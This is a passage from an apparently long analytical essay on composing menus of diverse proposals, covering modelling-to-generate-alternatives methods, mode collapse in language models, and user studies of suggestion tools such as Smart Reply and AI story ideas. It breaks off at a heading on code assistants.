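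Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981), in *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, explain that plans have to look different because people have knowledge they can't put into a model, and they can apply it only when they see alternatives that differ in ways they recognise. Asking for the second-best plan isn't enough, because it may differ from the best in just one decision, much as two proposals on a menu may both be reminders.

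Brill's method, Hop, Skip and Jump, works as follows:

1. Find the best plan by the aims in the model, such as the lowest cost.
2. Decide how much worse a plan may be, say 10 percent more expensive.
3. Among all the plans within that limit, find the one that makes least use of whatever the earlier plans used.
4. Repeat until there are enough plans, or until new ones stop being different.

Hopkins and colleagues use a related method for problems that involve a series of decisions, which they illustrate with routes through a network. After finding the cheapest route, they add a penalty of 5 for every link that an earlier route used, and solve again. The next three routes cost 8, 11 and 8, and the last of them has to reuse two links. The method is structured much like maximal marginal relevance, which came 17 years later, but the Hopkins method can construct new candidates instead of selecting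 from a fixed pool.

Brill and two colleagues wrote in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982) that planning problems often have many solutions that meet the model's aims nearly equally well but differ drastically in what they involve. They applied their method for generating alternatives to a land-use problem from a regional planning commission and obtained plans that met its targets with drastically different patterns of land use.

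Energy planners now use the approach widely. *G-ORACLE* (2026) reports that Neumann and Brown, using a model of the European power system, found a wide range of renewable designs that cost little more than the cheapest, which leaves policymakers considerable freedom. This supports the part of premise 4 about little loss of quality, at least for power systems, but clinics may not have as many good alternatives.

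Some researchers now think a few alternatives are too few. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) criticises older methods for producing only a handful, which may miss important ones. It instead maps the whole region of designs within 10 percent of the lowest cost. But somebody still has to choose a menu from the thousands of designs on that map to show a minister. Hopkins and colleagues wanted a small set because an analyst can cope with only a few.

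Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, also presented experimental evidence that people working with a computer decide better when they see a few different alternatives than when they see a homogeneous set, which is close to premise 5. The homogeneous sets they had in mind were the kind a sensitivity analysis produces, in which a planner slightly varies a model's inputs and gets variations on one plan.

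### Wants that nobody has listed

Expected utility of selection accounts only for the kinds of people the generator has considered. In an example from De Toni and colleagues, a bank refuses a person a loan, and an algorithm advises them to spend less each month. The bank's profile doesn't show that they have recently become seriously ill and have high medical bills. If every plan on the menu involves spending less, it may be excellent for all the customers in the model but useless to this person.

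A more cautious designer could drop the probabilities and choose the menu that minimises the largest possible *regret*, which is how far the best plan on the menu falls short of the best plan available. Plans 1 and 2 could leave the head of the clinic 6 points short, if she is kind C, while plans 1 and 3 would leave her at most 2 points short. Viappiani and Boutilier also analyse this criterion, and the theorem about menus and questions holds for it too. However, the worst case is taken only over the kinds on the list, so the method handles unknown probabilities but not wants that the list leaves out.

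Modelling to generate alternatives is a better reply, because it is meant to help with aims that are missing from the model. Plans that differ greatly in what they involve will probably also differ in ways that nobody thought to measure, and one of them may suit the person much better. This can fail, because plans can differ in many ways and still all share the one feature she can't accept, and the limit on cost may exclude the only plan without it. The generator may also treat the proposal she needs as a near-duplicate. For example, an assistant that has no information about patients without mobile phones would have little reason to show both a text message and an automated call.

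The chooser can also reject the whole menu. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, note that a designer can add "none of the above" to the possible answers. That answer is informative only if the model includes some wants that the menu fails to satisfy. The assistant learns far more from a sentence written by the chooser. If the head of the clinic writes that the building closes at six, the assistant can drop longer opening hours and look for plans it would otherwise have ranked too low to show. She then has to read another round of plans, and the method works only if she notices what is missing.

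## Whether language models can supply proposals that differ

Most methods for composing a menu select from candidates that already exist. If all of an assistant's hundred candidates are reminders, no selection method will put telephone triage on the menu. Premise 4 is that a system can find proposals that differ in ways the chooser cares about, with little loss of quality. That premise therefore depends on where the candidates come from.

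Proposals now often come from a language model, and the easiest way to get several is to repeat the same request. The model picks each word partly at random, so the answers can differ, but they are often nearly the same. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked for short stories beginning "Without a goodbye". Three of the answers they print are about a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Researchers use the term *mode collapse* when a model keeps returning to a few typical answers even though many others would be just as good.

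### Why the answers resemble each other

Developers train a chat model in stages. A *base model* first learns to predict text from a huge collection. Developers then train it on example answers, and after that on people's ratings, so that it gives the kind of answer people prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better, and write the rating of an answer as

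rating = true quality + α · log P(answer),

where P is the probability that the base model gives to the answer and α is the strength of the bias. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The more typical answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

Training on ratings moves the model towards highly rated answers, and a penalty of strength β keeps it near the base model. Among answers of equal true quality, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to P^(1 + α/β), where P is an answer's probability under the base model and α is how strongly the ratings favour answers with a higher P. Suppose the base model gives three equally good answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities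 become 78, 17 and 5 percent. The chance that two requests return the same answer rises from 38 to 64 percent.

The ratings can't be the whole cause, though. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how much one model's poems differed at each stage of its training. The score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after training on example answers, and 10.8 percent after training on preferences, so about 70 percent of the fall came before the preference training. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on examples can leave a model either less or more varied than the texts it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces one recurring story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias to the training material.

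### How similar they are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurements, in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot and had 25 models answer each question 50 times. They compared the answers by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. The similarity score is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and question, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company gave identical mottos when asked for one.

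These numbers make the answers look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the similarity of randomly paired answers, but most such pairs answer different questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs that answer the same question with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real likeness remains. But a designer can't tell from a score of 0.8 whether two proposals are near-duplicates. The score is also different from the similarity ρ in the formula for the gain from choosing, because ρ concerns the proposals' quality, not their content.

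Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and had another language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of all answers and in 85.1 percent of the 617 that committed to one metaphor. If three of those 617 were drawn at random, the chance that all three would be rivers is about 62 percent. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People might say "river" nearly as often, since the image is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

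*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition much closer to near-duplicates, counting two answers as different only if somebody who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on most of them. It agreed with the human labels 79 percent of the time. They then drew ten answers per question from each of 20 models. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the best car to buy in 2023, all five answers printed in the paper named the same Toyota. Eight of the researchers answered the same question, and each named a different car.

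Small models gave more varied answers. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters gave 6.74 different answers out of ten, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion gave 3.20. But the small model scored lower when Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also took quality into account, so some of its varied answers were poor.

### Raising the temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. A temperature of *T* raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the model picked a whole answer at once, a temperature of 3 would exactly undo the sharpening in the example above. But it picks one word (or part of a word) at a time, so a high temperature also makes wrong words more likely, and the text becomes incoherent.

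*Min-p* sampling is meant to prevent this by excluding words that are much less likely than the most likely one. Jiang and colleagues used it with a temperature of 2, and 61.2 percent of pairs still scored above 0.8. This result is weaker evidence about randomness in general than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the human ratings that the inventors of min-p had collected and found no sign that it increases diversity.

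Sometimes one option is so much more likely than the others that raising the temperature cannot even them out. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models prompts where each option should have come up equally often, and more than 94 percent of calls produced the same option. On some prompts, the gap between the options exceeded 14 on the logarithmic scale that models use, which means odds of more than a million to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

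### Asking for several answers at once

If a model writes its answers as a list, it can take earlier answers into account and avoid repeating them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared lists with separate requests on real users' questions, using 18 open models. Out of 50 answers, separate requests gave 13.7 different ones on average and lists gave 27.8. Average quality was lower for lists, at 3.7 compared with 4.9 for separate requests on a scale of 1 to 10. On a second set of questions, answers in lists were about a third as long as those from separate requests.

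We can check roughly whether that is a good trade for a menu of three. Suppose three separate answers have a ρ of 0.9, three answers from a list are unrelated, and the chooser's noise is half the spread in quality. By the formula, choosing from the list then gains her an extra 0.62 times the spread. The spread in Liu and colleagues' scores was about two points, so the list gains her about 1.2 points and costs her 1.2. (Part of the spread is between questions, so this is generous to the list.)

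The list seems better than break-even for two reasons. First, quality fell as the lists went on, and a menu of three needs only the beginning of a list. Second, the quality scores come from a *reward model*, a program trained on human preferences. If raters favour typical text, the program will give unusual answers lower scores even when they are just as good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models matched the ratings less well when raters disagreed, which is when a person most needs a choice.

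A variant is to ask for one answer, then keep asking for a different one, with the earlier answers left in the conversation. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and all three gave answers roughly as varied as those of the eight researchers. Rewording the question each time helped only a little, as did telling the models to be novel.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues go further with *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes together with the probability of each. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it repeats the same joke when asked for one but gives several when asked for a distribution, because a typical distribution of jokes contains several. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for American states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears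 in a large collection of training text, whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas. Asking only for answers with a probability below 10 percent makes the answers more unusual.

In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests. Quality, as judged by a language model, fell somewhat with the basic version, though less for large models. A version in which the model thinks step by step before answering avoided this loss in the larger models.

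### Variety that people notice

The gains in creative writing are in embedding scores, which can rise without any new ideas appearing. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five ways of rewording a request for a metaphor. The most effective, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, raised one measure of embedding spread from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance, though the most common idea did become less dominant. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many answers to the reworded request as to the original, so the count may have missed some new ideas.

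Zhang, Yu and colleagues did ask people. For each kind of text, 30 raters judged pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Separate requests | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, where the improvement came mostly from the request for probabilities. The poems improved by a quarter but were still closer to "somewhat similar" than to "somewhat dissimilar". So people notice the extra variety, but how much depends on the kind of text, and a designer can't infer it from an embedding score.

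The subject of a request may affect variety more than whether the request contains the word "creative". *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models and found that variety approached the human level for especially rare or unusual prompts. If this carries over to plans, the head of the clinic might get more varied proposals by describing her building, staff and patients than by asking for original ideas.

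### Changing the model, or using several

Developers can also train models to give more varied answers. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods, including Diverse Preference Optimization, which trains the model to prefer answers that are good but rare, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains it on many valid answers to the same request. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds rewards for novelty and surprise. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the model learns a set of labels that each lead to a different kind of answer, so a generator could request one answer per label.

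Adjusting a finished model has achieved less so far. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested two ways of steering a model's internal workings towards creative answers. On tasks that called for a sentence or a paragraph, these methods reduced repetition among each model's answers and similarity between different models' answers by only 2 to 7 percent.

Most people who build an assistant on somebody else's model can't use any of these remedies except prompting, but they can combine several models. The gain is limited because the models often give the same answers. Liu and colleagues scored each set of 50 answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. The best single model scored 23.8 percent, and taking half the answers from each of the two best models scored the same. Always picking the best model for each question would have scored 33.0 percent,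 but that requires knowing which model is best. A program trained to predict this scored 26.3 percent and took two to three times as long.

That score suits someone who wants a long list of proposals more than someone who wants a short one. The highest-scoring single model was very small and gave 42.6 different answers with an average quality of 3.0. GPT-5.4 scored lower, at 21.1 percent, with 27 different answers and an average quality of 4.7. Someone who will see only three proposals has no use for the rest and is probably better off with GPT-5.4.

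GPT-5.4 still repeated itself in almost half of its 50 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so slightly more. The models wrote about seven answers per list, so Liu and colleagues had to request several lists, and many of the repeats may be answers that had appeared in an earlier list. A person who dislikes the first menu and asks for another could therefore see many of the same proposals again, unless the prompt includes the ones she has already seen.

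### Generating along named dimensions

The remedies so far ask for different answers without specifying how they should differ. *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a writing tool that specifies this first. When the user enters a request, the language model proposes *dimensions*, the ways answers could vary. It then writes responses that take different positions on those dimensions. The user picks one or two dimensions, and the tool plots the responses along them.

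For the clinic, one dimension might be what the plan changes: how many patients turn up, how many need an appointment, or how many appointments there are. Another might be who does the extra work. Ten plans for reminders would all change how many patients turn up, so they would cover only one of the three options on the first dimension.

This is the only remedy here that ties the differences to something the chooser can check. But the same kind of model produces both the dimensions and the answers, so the dimensions may be typical ones. A plan can also take a new position on a dimension without being good, so choosing among the results still requires one of the methods for balancing quality and difference.

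### Where premise 4 holds

Current language models can probably supply proposals that differ when the texts are short and open-ended, such as names, jokes and slogans. A single well-worded request can produce noticeably different proposals, and the loss of quality near the top of the list seems small enough to accept. Sending the same request three times does not work. It is less certain that models can supply different stories and poems, because asking for a plain list barely changed the variety raters saw.

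When a question has many correct answers, a model can vary its proposals without adding errors. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on 40 such questions, each with at least 20 correct answers. It produced more of the correct answers, and nearly every answer it gave was still correct. When only one answer is correct, any proposal that differs from it in substance is wrong. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues add that people may prefer consistency to variety in health care and legal advice.

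Plans like the clinic's are the hardest to judge because the evidence comes mostly from creative writing and everyday questions, and the people and programs that judged the answers did not have to act on them. Three plans could count as different under the *NoveltyBench* rule and still all need a nurse the clinic doesn't have. A designer could apply the same rule by showing the head of the clinic two plans and asking her whether the second was worth her time.

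## Writing and image tools: what people do with several proposals

According to premise 5, people choose at least as well from a few different proposals as from a longer list of similar ones. Nobody can mark a choice between emails, stories or posters right or wrong, so researchers have measured how often people use a proposal, how much they change it, what readers think of the result, and how similar different people's results are.

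### Three short replies

Google built variety into Smart Reply from the beginning. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the version in the Inbox by Gmail app. It offered three replies that a user could send with one tap, and it helped with 10 percent of the replies people sent from the app on their phones.

A language model scored each possible reply by how likely it was, and the likeliest replies usually meant the same thing. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the top ten were all ways of saying yes, even after the program had marked down replies that would fit almost any message. A further step therefore applied two rules:

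1. No two replies may have the same meaning. The program had sorted its stock of replies into groups, such as "thank you" and "cannot make it", and it took only the best reply from each group.
2. If the top two replies include a yes and none of the top three is a refusal, the best refusal replaces the third reply. A similar rule adds a positive reply when all the others are negative.

The second rule was meant to "give the user a real choice". The model gave refusals low scores, perhaps because people who say no prefer to say it less directly.

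The rules let some near-duplicates through. The final menu for the meeting was "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". The program evidently put the first two in different groups, but most people would read both as yes. Someone who needed to ask what time the meeting was would have to type the question.

When Google switched off the diversity step and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5 percent of its previous level. Kannan and colleagues also point out that 20 percent of the replies people used came from the third position, which usually held the reply that differed from the other two. This is weaker evidence, because a third way of saying yes would also have attracted some clicks. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a version that finds candidate replies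 faster and keeps both rules.

Microsoft ran a similar test on Skype, its messaging service. *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019) gives the example of an invitation to lunch. The existing system might suggest "Sure", "No problem!" and "Ok", but "Sure", "Sorry I can't" and "What time?" would cover more of what a person might want to say. Because the intention behind a reply is unknown, the new method draws a possible intention at random 300 times, finds which of 15 candidate replies fits best each time, and shows the three chosen most often.

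Human judges found that, on a set of test messages, at least two of the three replies meant much the same thing 32 percent of the time under the old system and 20 percent under the new one. The rate of wrong replies rose only from 7.8 to 8.0 percent. Maximal marginal relevance, which penalises similarity, could remove as many duplicates, but it raised the rate of wrong replies to 12 percent. How much quality is lost by making the replies more varied therefore depends a good deal on the method.

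Deb and colleagues then gave the new system to a tenth of Skype's users for two weeks. Clicks on suggested replies rose by 4.7 percent. Clicks on the first reply barely changed, while clicks on the second rose by 10 percent and on the third by 7 percent. The new system mostly changed the second and third replies, so this pattern is consistent with the extra clicks coming from people whose answer had been missing from the menu.

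These two tests are the cleanest evidence that near-duplicates waste space on a menu, because the number of replies stayed at three and only their variety changed. People were also answering real messages, so a click meant they were using the reply as their answer. That makes it more informative than a click on the title of a library article. But the gains are small and may be mostly saved typing, since someone who wanted to decline lunch could have written "Sorry, I can't" themselves.

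### More phrases to choose from

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) varied the number of proposals instead. In the study, 156 people each wrote four short emails, such as birthday wishes to a boss or a request to a former colleague for a reference. The editor suggested nothing for one email, and one, three or six phrases at a time for the others. The suggestions were up to four words long and appeared whenever the writer stopped typing for a quarter of a second.

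| | No phrases | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that led to an acceptance | | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Seconds to select a phrase | | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Accepted phrases that the writer then changed | | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Words in the email that came from suggestions | | 14.7 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Seconds to write the email | 196 | 188 | 209 | 247 |
| People who found the number "just right" | | 34% | 62% | 44% |

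Writers accepted phrases more often when they had more to choose from, and they changed fewer of the phrases they accepted. The drop in changes is perhaps the better sign that choice helped, because it suggests that the phrases were closer to what people wanted to write. (The drop from one phrase to six was statistically significant, but the drop from one to three narrowly missed.)

Still, the extra phrases contributed much less than the first. If each phrase had an independent 10 percent chance of being good enough to accept, writers would accept one 27 percent of the time when shown three and 47 percent when shown six. The actual figures were 15 and 19 percent. The editor listed its most likely phrases first, so later ones were probably worse. They may also have resembled the earlier ones, and some writers may not have read that far. Buschek and colleagues did not track eye movements, so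 they can't separate these causes.

People picked phrases lower in the list less often. In lists of six, they picked the first phrase 5.8 percent of the time, the second 4.1, the third 2.8, the fourth 2.2, and the last two 1.6 percent each. These add up to 18 percent, compared with 17 percent for lists of three. By this count, which pools all the lists, most picks of the last three phrases replaced picks of the first three.

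Whether six phrases were better than three depended on whether the writer was a native English speaker. For native speakers, showing three phrases instead of one raised the odds of an acceptance by about half, and showing six raised them by no more than that. For everyone else, six phrases helped more than three. This is plausible, since people writing in a second language may recognise the right phrase without being able to produce it. So the best number of phrases to show can differ between two people writing the same email.

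Each suggested phrase after the first added about 0.6 seconds to a selection, and emails written with six suggestions took almost a minute longer than emails written with one. The time with three suggestions did not differ significantly from the time with one or none. People seem to have found some of the extra time worthwhile. They received a fixed payment, so they had a reason to hurry, but 22 percent said in their comments that the suggestions gave them inspiration, compared with 15 percent who mentioned efficiency.

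This experiment can't show whether three different phrases would have done better than six similar ones, which is a large gap for premise 5. It tested how many phrases people want, using an editor that showed the top-ranked phrases from GPT-2, an early language model, without trying to make them different. A few participants asked for more variety in meaning rather than wording. A current model would probably put the right phrase first more often, so a second or third phrase might add less. The time needed to read a list is less likely to have changed.

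The suggestions also affected what people wrote. In the birthday emails, phrases with the word "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common without suggestions as with them. In the emails confirming a job interview, references to an earlier conversation were at least ten times as common without suggestions, while phrases from the stock line "let me know if you have any questions" were three to ten times as common with them. These are the most striking differences from Buschek and colleagues' ranking of phrases, so the typical change was smaller. But a writer who accepts "let me know if you have any questions" may have been about to mention the earlier conversation, and anyone who measures success by counting accepted phrases would count this as a success.

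Buschek and colleagues also found that people who accepted more suggestions felt less like the author of their email, although most still agreed that they were the author. In this case, people's sense of control may have tracked how much control they actually had fairly well.

### Ideas for a story

If suggestions replace what people would have written, different people's texts should become more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people who each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote unaided, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five such ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

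Readers rated the stories for novelty and for what Doshi and Hauser call usefulness, meaning how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. Stories by writers with access to one idea scored 5.4 percent higher on novelty and 3.7 percent higher on usefulness than the unaided group's. With access to five ideas, the increases were 8.1 and 9.0 percent. The five-idea group's stories were also significantly more useful than the one-idea group's.

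Writers who could have up to five ideas asked for 2.55 on average, and only a quarter asked for all five. They received the ideas one at a time and could stop whenever they liked. This spares writers from reading ideas they don't want, though a writer who stops after two can't know whether the third would have been better.

The benefit again went mainly to people who had more trouble producing something themselves, in this case those who scored low on a short creativity test in which they named ten words as different from each other as possible. With five ideas available, low scorers' stories were 10.7 percent more novel and 11.5 percent more useful. High scorers wrote good stories in every group and gained almost nothing.

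Readers saw an improvement, but the writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the groups. This is another reason not to judge menus by asking people how well they did.

But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored the similarity between each story and the average of the others in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores were 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with five, an increase of about one percent. The paper also gives these increases as 10.7 and 8.9 percent, but those are percentages of the range of scores in the unaided group, which was only 8.1 points wide.

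Even a small rise in similarity matters for writers' control, because if everyone's stories move towards the same plots, each story depends less on who is writing it. But Doshi and Hauser did not ask people beforehand what they wanted to write, so we can't tell whether the AI ideas replaced things the writers cared about or just the first plot that came to mind.

Five ideas did not clearly prevent this any better than one, probably because the five were not very different. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) gave GPT-4 the same request for an adventure on another planet 30 times. They could see that the plots were similar even before measuring them. The plots averaged 91 on a similarity scale from 0 to 100.

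Wan and Kalman then tried to make the ideas more varied. They had a model invent ten characters with different cultural backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who loves comedy and technology. A model wrote 30 plots in the style of each character. The average similarity was 87 between plots by the same character and 83 between plots by different characters. People with access to these plots wrote stories that were as varied as those of people who had no AI help. There was some evidence that the stories were even more varied when each writer saw only one plot.

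This result is encouraging for varied proposals, but it concerns variety between people. The argument for deliberately different proposals concerns variety among the options each person sees, and a company could easily provide one kind without the other. If a thousand writers each get one plot and all the plots are different, their stories will differ, but no writer has a choice of plot. If a generator shows everyone the same three very different plots, each writer has a real choice, but the thousand stories will cluster around those three plots.

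The timing of the AI's contribution may also matter. Wan and Kalman cite an experiment by Chen and Chan on advertising copy. Ads became 60 percent more similar when people used AI to write them, but only 32 percent more similar when people used it to review what they had written. The head of the clinic might therefore benefit from writing down her own plan before she looks at the assistant's proposals. She could then compare them with her plan and still choose one of them.

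### Picking one from a set

Showing varied proposals is useful only if people are willing to pick the unusual ones. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, suspected that they are not. Psychologists have found that when people see a group of objects, such as circles of different sizes, they quickly form an impression of the average. Chen and Jiao wanted to know whether this impression also draws people towards the average design when they choose the one they like.

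They showed 50 people sets of eight posters, made by hand to imitate what an image tool might produce. The posters ran from very sparse, at −3, to very busy, at +3. The two kinds of set were made up as follows:

| | Positions of the eight posters | Picks won by the two counted central posters |
|---|---|---|
| Varied sets | −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, +1, +2, +3 | 56% |
| Uniform sets | −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, +1 | 34% |

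Each person chose a favourite from eight sets of each kind. Chen and Jiao conclude that variety makes people choose options nearer the middle, so people may choose more conservatively when image tools show them more diverse pictures.

The comparison is flawed, and the gap between 56 percent in the varied sets and 34 percent in the uniform ones may come entirely from the counting method. The uniform sets had four posters at the centre, but Chen and Jiao counted picks of only two of them, so that both kinds of set would have two counted posters out of eight. If the other two were equally popular, central posters won about 68 percent of picks in the uniform sets, more than in the varied ones. Relative to chance, people would still have favoured the centre more strongly in the varied sets (56 percent where chance gives 25, against 68 where chance gives 50). But nearly everything in a uniform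 set is central, so people have little room to show a preference for the centre.

People who saw a varied set picked the two middle posters more than twice as often as chance would predict. This could be due to the impression of the average or to a *compromise effect*, in which people favour an option because it lies between others. The simplest explanation is that a moderately busy poster looks better than an almost empty or an overcrowded one. An experimenter could test this by showing the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another. If people like it equally well in both, the set does not explain their preference.

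Even taken at face value, the result doesn't mean that uniform sets are better for the person choosing. In the varied sets, 44 percent of picks went to posters outside the middle, and some of these may have been two or three steps away from it. The uniform sets contained no such posters to pick. Someone who likes sparse posters can choose one from a varied set.

The designer of a menu of three proposals should still allow for people's tendency to choose the middle option. If two proposals are extreme and the third is moderate, many people will choose the moderate one, and the other two will add less than their difference from it would suggest. The clinic's three plans don't have this problem, because longer opening hours, telephone triage and fewer follow-ups don't lie on one scale, so none of them is in the middle.

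Unlike the poster study, *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) had a standard for judging which choice was best. It gave 156 students three tasks, such as choosing a drone to watch for wildfires, and they picked from two, eight or 16 engineering designs produced by an AI system. A flight simulator had tested each design, and a formula that gave equal weight to cost, lift, carrying capacity and time in the air determined which was best.

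Students picked the best design less often from eight or 16 designs than from two. Xu and colleagues conclude that many options weaken people's judgement, and advise tool designers to consider limiting how many options they show at once. The experiment is a poor basis for this advice. Someone who guesses is right half the time with two designs and one time in 16 with 16 designs, so accuracy would fall even if judgement stayed the same. Each number of designs also came with a different task. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of options was not the main thing they varied, and call for a more direct test.

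The paper's counts suggest that the students coped rather well. When they saw only performance figures, 66 of them (about 42 percent) picked the best of 16 designs, nearly seven times the rate expected from guessing. Some of the others may have picked a design that was almost as good.

In the study, the same students saw the designs as performance figures, as rotating pictures, and as both. In the task with two designs, the better one looked odd. Of the 155 students who chose it from the figures alone, 55 switched to the conventional one when they also saw the pictures. Across the tasks, students were generally best at finding the top design when they saw only the figures.

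The students may have been prejudiced against odd-looking drones, or they may have noticed something the simulator left out. One rejected the design with the best figures because "I don't think it would actually work in real life", and others thought that asymmetrical drones would be harder to build or repair. These worries are sensible, and this kind of knowledge makes asking a person worthwhile. A designer who wants unusual proposals to be judged fairly could show the figures before the pictures, as Xu and colleagues also suggest.

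This bears on premise 5 because deliberately different proposals will often look unfamiliar. The head of a clinic who has always worked with reminders may dismiss telephone triage at a glance. A generator can propose it, but that gives her more control only if she considers it seriously enough to find out whether it suits her.

### Keeping many versions and arranging them

The main argument for showing only a few proposals is that reading many takes effort. A designer could instead keep all the proposals and make them easier to compare. In *ABScribe*, Reza, Dushniku and colleagues (2023) describe a writing tool they built on this principle. They cite earlier design research suggesting that people who consider at least five versions side by side can get better ideas and are less likely to settle on one too soon.

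In an ordinary chat assistant, each new version of a paragraph appears below the last, so the writer has to scroll back to find an earlier one or paste them all into the document. ABScribe keeps the versions of a passage in the same place in the text. The writer moves the mouse over a row of buttons to see each version within the surrounding sentences. Every instruction, such as "make it shorter", becomes a button that the writer can reuse on other passages.

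Twelve writers tried ABScribe and a standard editor with a chat assistant. With each tool, they produced 24 versions in 15 minutes: eight each of a title or subject line, a sentence and a paragraph in an email or social media post. Writers reported a far lower workload with ABScribe (by 1.2 standard deviations) and rated the revision process far higher (by 2.4).

Their comments explain why. One writer said that with the standard editor she would have felt she had to commit early to one version of a sentence. Another gave up about halfway through because the document had become so long that he couldn't find a version he remembered liking, and he "just grabbed whatever" to finish. So a long menu can lead people to a worse pick because they can't find a better proposal they have already seen. The formula for the gain from choosing leaves this out, since it assumes the chooser remembers everything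 she has read.

The experiment favored the tool, however, because Reza and colleagues required 24 versions and the tool was built for managing many versions. They didn't compare 24 well-arranged versions with three, so we don't know whether the writers needed more than three. The ratings also came from the writers, who judged statements that closely matched what the tool was built to do. One of these, on how far they could decide which versions to keep, drop or alter, measured how much control they felt they had. Readers did not compare the finished texts, and the experiment with recipes showed that an easier layout doesn't guarantee a better choice.

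The 24 versions were also manageable because the writers had asked for most of the differences by name: longer or shorter, more or less formal, with more varied words, with emojis. A writer who presses the "shorter" button knows what will change before she reads the result, and she can skip the button if length isn't the problem. Reza and colleagues also cite a study by Dang and others in which people preferred choosing among several suggestions to writing instructions, because instructions took more effort. A button that repeats an old instruction removes some of that effort.

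This works best when a glance is enough to judge a proposal. The head of the clinic could go through ten reminders this way in a minute or two, see each one as her patients would, and keep the clearest. For the three plans, a better layout would help her find the text of each plan and see how they differ, but she would still have to ask whether her nurse has time for the telephone calls.

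## Code assistants: one suggestion, several, or a tested shortlist

A computer can quickly test many proposed programs by running them on inputs whose correct outputs are already known, then discard those that fail before a person spends any time on them. Proposals for how a clinic should handle telephone triage can't be tested quickly in such large numbers.

Tests don't always help, because half a line of code in an unfinished function usually can't run, and plenty of working code has no tests. In those cases, the programmer has to judge a suggestion by reading it.

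### One suggestion at the cursor, or none

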